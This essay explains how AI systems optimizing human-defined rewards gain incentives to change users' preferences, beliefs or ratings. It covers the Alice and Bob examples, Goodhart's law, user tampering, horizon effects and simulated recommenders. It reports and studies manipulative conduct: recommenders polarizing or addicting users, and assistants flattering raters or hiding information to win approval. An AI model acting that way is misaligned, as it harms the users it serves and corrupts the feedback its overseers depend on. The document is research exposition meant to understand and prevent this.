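# Changing people's preferences as a way to meet goals that people define

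## How a goal defined by people makes people a means to it

Many AI systems have goals that refer to people. A video site's software scores well when viewers keep watching, and a chat assistant scores well when users rate its answers highly. Such goals are convenient because nobody has to write down what makes a good video or a good answer. Viewers and users provide the standard through what they watch and how they rate. But this also makes them a means to a high score. A system can raise its score by serving people better, or by changing what they want, believe or approve of. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have discussed the second method since at least 2014.

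*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment about Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, which it could do by, for example, finding healthy meals she enjoys. But during training it learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and goes along with her eating fast food. Nobody in the story set out to harm her, and Alice ends up "truly satisfied".

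Changing a person's preferences is not wrong in itself. A cooking teacher who teaches a pupil to like bitter greens also changes the person who will judge the next meal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shift preferences, treats preference change as natural and is concerned with large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially when they leave the person worse off. "Influence" means any difference, good or bad, that a system makes to someone's preferences, beliefs or judgments, compared with what they would have been without it. "Manipulation" is illegitimate influence, such as influence that works by deception or exploits a weakness. People disagree about which influence counts as manipulation, but both routes to a high score exist wherever one draws the line.

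### Where the score comes from

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, products) to show a user. Nobody can observe taste directly, so the software infers it from behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of using what a person has played or bought, and what people with similar histories chose. Platforms have largely moved away from relying on users' own ratings, which predict behaviour less well. A commercial platform's goal is itself a behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or more time on the site.

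The simplest recommender predicts which item the user is most likely to click next and shows that one. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward such as a click, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that raise its total reward over time. The system's designers choose the horizon, which is the number of future steps that the objective counts. A myopic system counts only the present step.

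A system's time horizon matters because changing a person often worsens the system's results at first and improves them later, and a myopic system gains nothing from the later improvement. It can still change people, since what they see affects them whatever the software's objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing how it will affect its users' internal states. They argue that long-horizon training also gives the system a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

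Chat assistants commonly get their reward from human feedback. People compare or rate answers, developers use those judgments to fit a reward model (a learned predictor of human approval), and reinforcement learning then tunes the assistant to score well on that model. The reward model stands in for people during training and reproduces their errors as well as their good judgment. If raters cannot spot mistakes that are stated confidently, those mistakes score well. "Feedback gaming" means getting good ratings by exploiting the rater's weaknesses or limited view instead of doing the task well.

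### Why a better causal model does not help

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is roughly the claim that a statistical regularity breaks down once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, in all of which a "regulator" has a true goal but can act only on a proxy metric. In regressional Goodhart, selecting hard on an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's errors. In extremal Goodhart, that selection can push the situation into an extreme region where the metric no longer tracks the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals can exploit the metric. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal.

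They divide causal Goodhart into three forms, and school tests illustrate two of them. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of the scores on two different tests, so one score becomes a less reliable guide to the other. A teacher who alters the grades manipulates the metric without changing how much students learn. In the third form, the regulator acts on an intermediary, a variable on the causal chain from the goal to the metric.

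That last form fits Alice. Good service affects her state of mind, and her state of mind produces the rating. An assistant that works on her state of mind directly intervenes in the middle of that chain. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this, the goal and the metric become independent once the regulator sets the intermediary to a fixed value. If the assistant can make Alice content with any dinner at all, her contentment is no evidence of how good the dinner was.

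This error is easily confused with a more familiar kind of causal error. Suppose long conversations tend to earn high ratings because pleased users keep talking. An assistant that pads its conversations to raise its ratings has mistaken a correlate for a cause, and the padding won't work. A system with a better causal model, or one that tries padding and observes the result, will drop it. So one might hope that causal Goodhart fades as systems improve, though Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, thinks causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people normally appreciate.

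Unlike padding, changing the rater does raise ratings. A system that better understands what causes high ratings is therefore more likely to soothe Alice and less likely to pad. This is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart, which they say requires neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding of the relationships. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that the windmills alter the wind. Any mistake in Alice's case was made by the people who chose the metric and did not foresee the effects of acting on it.

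### When approval is evidence and when it is the goal

The problem depends on what the approval was for. When a programmer accepts or rejects an assistant's code, the decision is evidence of whether the code runs, which is what everybody cares about. An assistant that talks the programmer into accepting broken code has corrupted a measurement, but anyone can still show that the code is broken by running it.

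Now suppose a company defines its assistant's goal as satisfied users, and satisfaction isn't a proxy for anything else. Alice is satisfied, so her rating is accurate and the assistant has met its goal. The metric matches the goal, so there is no Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. If the outcome still looks wrong, as it would have to Alice when she first asked for help, the fault is in how the company defined the goal.

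When approval is evidence that a goal was met, better measurement helps, such as a second rater, an automatic test, or a follow-up a year later. It does not help when satisfaction is itself the goal, because soothing Alice would still count as success even if her satisfaction were measured perfectly.

Real systems are often in both positions at once, depending on whose goal is in question. A click is revenue to the platform, or close to it, but at best weak evidence of what is good for the user. A platform that gets more clicks by changing its users meets its own goal, while the clicks become a worse guide to the users' interests. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper in favour of fitting models to individuals, acknowledges this danger and calls it "preference laundering". Through prolonged interaction, the system's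 own objectives become part of the user's preferences, after which serving the user looks the same as serving the objective.

### What there is to change

Suppose Alice gives her assistant five stars one evening. The assistant may have changed a preference, so that she cares less about her heart than she used to. It may have changed a belief by telling her, truly or falsely, that fast food is less harmful than she thought. It may have changed only her judgment of this one meal, by describing it without saying what was in it. Or it may have changed only the rating, by asking for it straight after dessert, when she would have given anything five stars.

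Only the loss of concern for her heart is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or values. Franklin and colleagues use psychologists' terms to distinguish preferences from beliefs. Conative states, such as preferences, concern what the world ought to be like, and cognitive states, such as beliefs, concern what it is like. Carroll and colleagues, whose paper includes the Alice example, don't need this distinction for their mathematics. They use "cognitive state" to cover preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations.

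The difference between changing beliefs and changing preferences matters a lot when reading the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a range of laboratory studies have measured changes in people's beliefs after they interact with AI systems, and that training on user feedback could make AI-generated content even more persuasive. These findings and warnings are about persuasion, and someone who changes their mind about a fact may still want the same things.

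People's momentary behaviour can differ from their preferences even when no system has changed those preferences. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a model of users in which an impulsive self makes choices that a reflective self later regrets. Such a user's clicks are poor evidence of what they prefer, so software that maximizes engagement can leave them worse off without changing their preferences. In the model, the outcome depends on the content and can differ between celebrity news and science videos. In *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, Burr, Cristianini and colleagues argue that the feedback learning systems commonly use could steer people away from what benefits them and widen the gap between their actions and their goals, as in addictive behaviour.

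These categories overlap. Franklin and colleagues stress that preference and behaviour cause each other, since people also come to like what they have been doing. Someone who watches short clips for a month, mostly because they are there, may develop a taste for them.

All this makes logs of behaviour hard to interpret. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* that when a system keeps learning from users it also acts on, its score may rise because it has learned something about them, because they have changed, or because it has taught them to behave in a way that suits its objective. Franklin and colleagues also cite a more basic obstacle, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed formally: without normative assumptions, nobody can learn both an agent's preferences and how rationally it pursues them from observation alone.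 So a click on junk is not enough to tell whether the user really prefers it or had a lapse.

### Where the argument comes from

The worry about wishes that come true in the wrong way is very old. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, mentions genies, King Midas and a 1947 story about machines, *With Folded Hands*. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI fulfils its goal as written, but in a way its programmers did not foresee and would have rejected. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can only please the sponsor in ordinary ways, with helpful answers, a delightful personality and money. Later it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

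That example includes both routes and the point about causal models, since the AI switches because it has come to understand its situation better. Danaher (2014), in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom's answer to the objection that such a clever system would know what its programmers meant. Bostrom answers that it may well know, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Danaher also notes a standing objection, which he attributes to Richard Loosemore, that the argument assumes one style of AI design, which developers need not follow.

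Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, moved the idea from brain surgery to social media. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers an algorithm that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. He argues that the algorithm does better if, instead of just showing users what they already like, it changes their preferences so that they become more predictable. It can then show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense.

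Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose a reader with mixed tastes clicks on half of whatever appears, while a partisan clicks on 90% of items from one side and 10% from the other. Both click on half of a random mixture, but a recommender that knows the partisan's side can raise the partisan's rate to 90%. Suppose also that turning the mixed reader into a partisan takes ten unwelcome items, which the reader clicks only 30% of the time. The recommender loses two clicks over those ten items, then gains 0.4 of a click on each later item, so it breaks even at the fifteenth. If the objective covers only ten items, changing the reader lowers the total. If it covers a hundred, changing the reader yields 84 clicks instead of 50. Whether actual readers change this way, and whether extremity makes people predictable, are factual questions that this example doesn't settle.

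Russell proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences, and which starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. This treats behaviour as evidence, which is an improvement on treating clicks as the goal. But the goal is still defined by people's preferences, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists among its open questions how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) compares this danger to the way culture and propaganda already mould people to comply with existing power structures.

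The passage in *Human Compatible* claims that the incentive exists, that recommenders have learned to act on it, and that people have changed as a result, with consequences that include the resurgence of fascism. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts in principle that the incentive exists but doubts the other two claims. It suggests that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would probably be hard to detect amid the noise and the much larger gain from matching the tastes people already have. The post does accept that an algorithm can gain by introducing someone to a new YouTube channel, since that person's later clicks may then be easier to predict. But this works by giving people information, and the post reads Russell as making the stronger claim that the algorithms change what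 people want. A reply to the post mentions that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, using a method that plans at least a little way ahead, but admits that a myopic method might have worked just as well. Russell's later wording is more cautious about the social consequences ("may be contributing" to polarization), but he still writes that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people.

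## When theory says that changing the person pays

Russell's argument about click-through was informal, and the example of the mixed reader and the partisan used invented numbers. Later work is more exact about when changing a person raises a system's score. Causal diagrams can show whether a system could gain anything by changing someone, and decision models with explicit rewards can show whether it would gain more than it gives up.

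### From a recommendation to a reward

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows stand for cause and effect. Squares are the system's decisions, diamonds are utility (the quantity the system is trained to maximize), and circles are everything else. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system would gain from controlling.

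One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The diagram has two paths from posts to clicks. One is direct, because some posts suit the user better than others. The other runs through the user's opinions, since posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect what the user clicks on.

To test whether the path through opinions matters, Everitt and colleagues imagine that the user sees the same posts but has the opinions they would have had after seeing some other posts. If this changes the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy, there is an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy outscores it.) The incentive is instrumental because controlling opinions is a means to getting clicks. For instance, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so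 a recommender might get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to utility. The user's initial opinions don't meet this condition. They affect clicks, and the system would gain if it could set them, but its decision can't change them. Its decision can change the user's later opinions, which also affect clicks, so those do meet the condition.

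Passing the test only shows that the incentive is possible. Some set of numbers that fits the diagram would produce it, but the actual numbers may not. If posts barely moved anyone's opinions, or if people clicked equally often whatever their opinions, the path would still exist, but the system would gain nothing from it. The method also can't compare the strength of different incentives, as its authors acknowledge. The theorems cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy can count as one.

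### Learnable tampering and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply these diagrams to recommenders that learn over many rounds. Such a system usually keeps a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as how often they clicked on each category of article in the last hour and the last day. Users with identical records can still have different interests. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. The first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable to the diagram for the user's opinions, preferences, beliefs and interests, terms they use interchangeably.

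With that variable in place, the path starts with a recommendation that changes the user's hidden opinions. Those opinions affect whether the user clicks on the next recommendation. The system records the click, and the reward function turns the record into a number. Designers want the system to use a shorter path, in which the user clicks on a recommendation because it suits them, but a click earns the same reward on either path.

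Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions as a means to later engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden opinions and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes different recommendations from the policy that the same training would have produced in an imaginary world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but doesn't guarantee it, because training may never find a policy that gets the extra reward.

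The definition of exploitation covers any recommender whose choices depend on how they will change people, for better or worse. Suppose a recommender learns that sensational headlines destroy users' trust, so it shows fewer of them. In the imaginary world, where headlines have no lasting effect, it would have shown more. By this definition the recommender exploits tampering, even though it leaves users' trust intact.

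Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function. In their model, a click is worth the same before and after the user's opinions change, so the user is part of the environment, not the reward. This model fits a platform whose goal is clicks, but it fits less well when the goal is to give people what they want, because a change in the person then also changes the standard for judging whether the system met that goal.

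### A decision process with a changeable judge

For that case, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

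- a set of states of the outside world, S
- a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, Θ
- a set of actions open to the system, A
- a transition function, T, which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function R<sub>θ</sub> for each cognitive state θ, which scores any step as the person would score it in that state

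The last part allows a person to judge steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, someone may want an assistant to refuse them a cigarette tomorrow, knowing that they will want one then. Each step can therefore have several scores, and the best policy depends on which scores are added up. With *real-time reward*, the person scores each step when it happens. With *final reward*, they score the whole sequence at the end. With *myopic reward*, the system considers only the current step, using the person's current score.

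Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice of objective still has to be made in a seemingly simpler model, which treats the person's cognitive state as one more part of the world and keeps a single reward function. The most natural version of that model implicitly chooses real-time reward, and any other version leaves the choice open, as their own model does.

They measure influence against a baseline in which the system always does nothing. People change even when the system does nothing, and not always predictably, so the baseline is a probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that the person might go through. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

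Carroll and colleagues' definition is broader than Everitt and colleagues' because it includes side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to unsettle the user. The system gains nothing from unsettling the user, so it has no instrumental control incentive. But every optimal policy unsettles the user, so the system has an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition. They chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably harmless.

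It's often unclear what would count as doing nothing. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. With a different choice, the same policy could count as influencing people instead of leaving them alone.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is about Bob, who can be in his natural state or be a conspiracy theorist. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. These are his scores:

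| Bob's state when he scores the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see it.

Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward and Bob starts in his natural state. The first conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, because Bob scores it by his natural preferences. But it also changes those preferences, so every later conspiracy theory earns 100 points. Doing nothing earns 10 points at every step.

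| Steps counted | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system's best policy is to leave Bob alone. With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert him immediately and keep him converted. Mixed policies don't help, because waiting only delays the gains and stopping partway loses another 100 points.

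The other objectives lead to different choices with the same numbers. Final reward favours converting Bob even if there is only one step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values the step at 100 in retrospect. If it does nothing, he values the step at 10. The natural Bob's objection doesn't count because final reward uses only the preferences Bob has at the end. Under myopic reward, the system leaves the natural Bob alone, because he values doing nothing at 10 and seeing the conspiracy theory at −100. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic system keeps showing him conspiracy theories.

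If the scores are right, Bob gains more than he loses by being converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that concluding that conversion is best relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare can be added up over time, and that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from another. Perhaps the natural Bob should have reported a much larger loss, in proportion to the number of steps at stake. But the converted Bob could then inflate his own score in response, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever.

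Another of their examples shows the problem with adding up scores even more clearly. A person in their ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of the person would rather the system did nothing. Yet over three steps, inaction totals 15 points, while influencing twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The influenced person gives both options higher scores, so the system gets more real-time reward by influencing them.

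The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so an influence incentive is not by itself evidence of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues apply Bob's exact numbers to Diana, who is lying tired on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue, even on days when she is tired. The optimal policies are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the trainer.

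### Why a long horizon favours influence

The result for Bob doesn't depend on large numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the outcome of every action is certain. The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the uninfluenced one. They move to the influenced state only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and they can't go back.

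Under these conditions, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at long enough horizons if some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after influencing the person than the best average the system can earn without ever influencing them. The influenced person scores the reward after the influence, and any fixed difference between the two averages is enough, however small.

The proof builds a policy that goes to where it can influence the person, does so, and then collects the higher average reward. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so the policy loses only a fixed amount of reward on the way. The gain grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. Because there are finitely many non-influencing policies, some horizon is long enough for this policy to beat them all.

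The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when left alone. But suppose his conversion were permanent, and that afterwards he scored conspiracy theories at only 11, compared with the 10 he used to give for inaction. Converting him loses the system 110 points in the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains it 1 point in each later step, so converting him gives a higher total only if the horizon is at least 112 steps.

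The theorem sets no general limit on how long "long enough" might be. It also gives every step equal weight, whereas many reinforcement learning systems use a discount factor, which makes each step count for less than the one before. Kasirzadeh and Evans include one in their model of recommenders. Whether a small lasting gain is enough then depends on how much weight later steps get. With a factor of 0.99, Bob's extra point per step adds up to only 99 points over an endless future, which doesn't make up for the 110. With a factor of 0.995, it adds up to 199, which does.

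### Why a short horizon is no cure

Carroll and colleagues use a model of clickbait to show why keeping horizons short can fail. A misleading headline gets more immediate engagement than ordinary news, but it disillusions the user, who engages less from then on.

Suppose a trusting user gives 5 points for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait, but clickbait disillusions the user, who then gives 2 for anything. A myopic system picks clickbait because 8 is more than 5. Over ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 points, whereas ordinary news would have earned 50. A system that looks even two steps ahead shows ordinary news at the first step, because it can show clickbait at the second. If it makes a new two-step plan at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. But a system that plans for a fixed end date will show clickbait at the last step, when losing the user's trust can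 no longer lower its score.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that trains on one step at a time can't learn a plan that takes twenty steps to change someone.
- It gives influence more time to repay its cost, as with Bob.
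- It brings delayed costs into the total, as with clickbait, and so can make influence stop paying.

The same kind of influence can show all three effects. In one of their constructed examples, the system needs two steps to influence the person and loses 10 points in each. It then earns 9 points, then 8, and one fewer in each later step, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step. With two to five steps it is possible but earns less in total than leaving the person alone. It earns more with six to fifteen steps, and less again from sixteen on. In another of their examples, influence earns more for every odd horizon and not for any even one, though they don't expect to see this in practice.

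Choosing a horizon is harder in real systems, which can influence people in many ways at once. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn to form addictive habits in users, which takes time to do and to produce results. They wrote that it was still an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders had learned such strategies.

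It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is, because a system that looks myopic, making one choice at a time, may still optimize for long-term results. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user's whole viewing session would last, which depends partly on what the system recommends later. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the predictions take those later recommendations into account, and the next version chooses better in light of them. Repeatedly evaluating a policy and then improving it is a standard method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy that openly long-horizon training would find. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a system is that of its longest-term metric. They add that prediction errors, changing conditions,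 and the filters that platforms apply afterwards may all weaken this effect by an unknown amount.

### What real systems maximize

Applying the model to a real system requires deciding whose judgment its training rewards, and at what moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that use reinforcement learning maximize real-time reward. The reward is engagement, such as a click, which reflects what the person likes at that moment, even if earlier recommendations have changed it. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click maximizes myopic reward instead. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues believed that most deployed recommenders were myopic, despite growing interest in reinforcement learning.

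This reading treats a click as the user's evaluation, which the first section gave reasons to doubt. It also needs three assumptions about training. The system's record of a user must contain enough to reveal the user's cognitive state. Different users in the same cognitive state must react to recommendations the same way, so that what the system learns from one applies to another. And the training data must cover the range of people that the system will later meet. With a long history of clicks from millions of users, these are plausible approximations, but Kasirzadeh and Evans' example of two students shows how the first can fail. Even then, the incentive doesn't disappear, because a system that can't tell which users are persuadable can still gain from a policy that persuades enough of them on average.

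Carroll and colleagues describe the standard practice for language models, in which annotators read complete answers and choose the better one, as similar to final reward. Each token (a word or piece of a word) can be treated as one step. Everything in the answer can affect the annotator's state of mind as they read, and they judge the whole answer in the state of mind they end up in. If a confident tone in the first sentence makes them less likely to check the third, they will judge the third more favorably. Training therefore rewards whatever wins the annotator over by the end, which can include flattery, an air of authority, or leaving out inconvenient information.

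Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. The reading also assumes that each annotator starts every comparison in the same state of mind, unaffected by the previous answer. If the whole answer counts as a single step, the same training looks like myopic reward. Flattery is still possible with a one-step horizon, because an entire answer is long enough to flatter someone.

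In longer conversations, the training objective depends on when the user gives feedback. It resembles real-time reward if the user gives a thumbs up or down after every reply and training maximizes the total over the conversation, and final reward if the user rates the conversation once at the end. In 2024, the authors did not know of any common practice of training on the total of per-reply ratings over a whole conversation.

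The incentive also depends on who judges the answers. When paid annotators compare answers written for somebody else, the model has a direct incentive to influence the annotators. This affects users only if the habits that win annotators' approval also influence users, or if users later become the judges. So evidence that a model has learned to please its annotators does not by itself show that it changes what users want.

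All these correspondences are idealized. In practice a reward model combines the judgments of many people in many states of mind, and Carroll and colleagues concede that this mixture is hard to analyse. They think an arbitrary mixture is unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's present and future preferences, so they regard their idealized versions as, if anything, too favourable to current methods.

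### What the theory leaves open

The theorem assumes that a changed person yields more reward per step, which may not be true of real people. A recommender may barely be able to shift anyone's tastes, or the people it shifts may be no more profitable than before. In the limiting case, which Carroll and colleagues call "uninfluenceable", every policy leaves the person on their natural course, so no objective can create an influence incentive. Real people can surely be influenced, but the gain from changing them may still be small compared with the gain from matching their existing tastes, as the Effective Altruism Forum post suggested.

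The theory also describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces. A system has to influence people by chance and then observe that doing so raised its score. Kasirzadeh and Evans show in a simulation that a simple learning algorithm can find a policy that tampers with users' preferences, but they chose an algorithm that provably converges on the best policy. The deep learning methods that large platforms use have no such guarantee, and could settle on a harmless policy even when one that tampers would score higher.

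The lack of an incentive doesn't guarantee a harmless system either. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that maximizes watch time for a user who likes either comedy or drama. The user will watch whatever matches their taste, but will also watch addictive content regardless of taste. Matching the user's taste and showing addictive content therefore score equally well, so which one the system learns depends on details of training that the theory leaves out.

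To find out what outcome a trained system is acting to bring about, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing the suspected outcome by other means and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. They apply this test to an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the system was rewarded for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the trained system, it still carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin wasn't enough to explain its behaviour. The same test would work on a recommender suspected of changing its users. In a simulation, one can hold users' opinions at the point toward which the recommender has been pushing them and check whether it stops pushing.

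## What simulated recommenders learn to do to simulated users

A system may never learn during training to change people's preferences, even when doing so would raise its score. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to test whether systems learn to do this. In a simulation, they know what each user wants and how each recommendation changes that, and they don't have to manipulate real people.

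### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that scores well when it correctly predicts what users will click. If it raised its score by making users easier to predict, as in Russell's argument, that would be an example of auto-induced distributional shift, the paper's term for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prevents a crash it predicted.

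An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. It is *revealed* to a learning algorithm if the algorithm, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender would predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable users left the site, so an incentive to drive them away is present. If the training algorithm gets no data on how recommendations affect who comes back, the incentive stays hidden. A developer can therefore reveal an incentive by switching algorithms, without changing the objective.

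Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" to see which algorithms do this. The tests are problems so simple that a system will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers at every step and is penalized by the square of each error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the expected loss at the next step. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the total expected loss over the two steps falls. A system passes the test if it still predicts zero.

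The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A system that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. But the training algorithm counts only the present reward, so a system that behaves as its designers intended will defect. Cooperating means giving up reward now to change the situation the system will face later, as a recommender might do with a user.

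Systems trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning AI systems. It trains many copies of a system side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Systems then often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short. Each copy was still learning from the same short-sighted objective, but the copies that had sacrificed reward earlier were now benefiting from that sacrifice, so they scored well and the procedure made more copies of them.

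That explanation applies only to intervals longer than one step, but some systems failed even when the procedure compared them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a system that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a moment ago. Its present reward therefore tends to be higher, and that reward is credited to cooperation. They found support for this in Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. With no population and only the present step counted, it still learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although only from a specially chosen starting point. So, as with YouTube's repeated retraining, setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

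Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each system to a different copy of the environment at every step. A system that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever system comes next, and its own score suffers by comparison. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten systems compared at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

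### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic, and more or less likely to visit the site depending on how much they liked the article.

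Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those from population-based training had changed their users more when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders can use the incentive.

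A site that loses its unpredictable visitors may appear to have changed people's tastes when it has only changed who visits. In this simulation, the site changed both people's tastes and who visited. The results held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than individual interests did.

Context swapping didn't work here. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. The method relies on the copies of the environment staying similar. Once each copy has developed its own audience, the best recommendations differ from copy to copy, and a recommender that keeps moving between copies can't adapt to any of them.

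Krueger and colleagues stress that users in this simulation change "by construction". Every recommender changes them, including those trained in the ordinary way. The experiment showed that a different training procedure can change users more, even when the measure of success is the same.

### Polarizing users to earn clicks later

Krueger and colleagues' recommenders learned to predict clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead used Q-learning to train a recommender explicitly to maximize clicks over time. In each session, it makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It earns one point per click.

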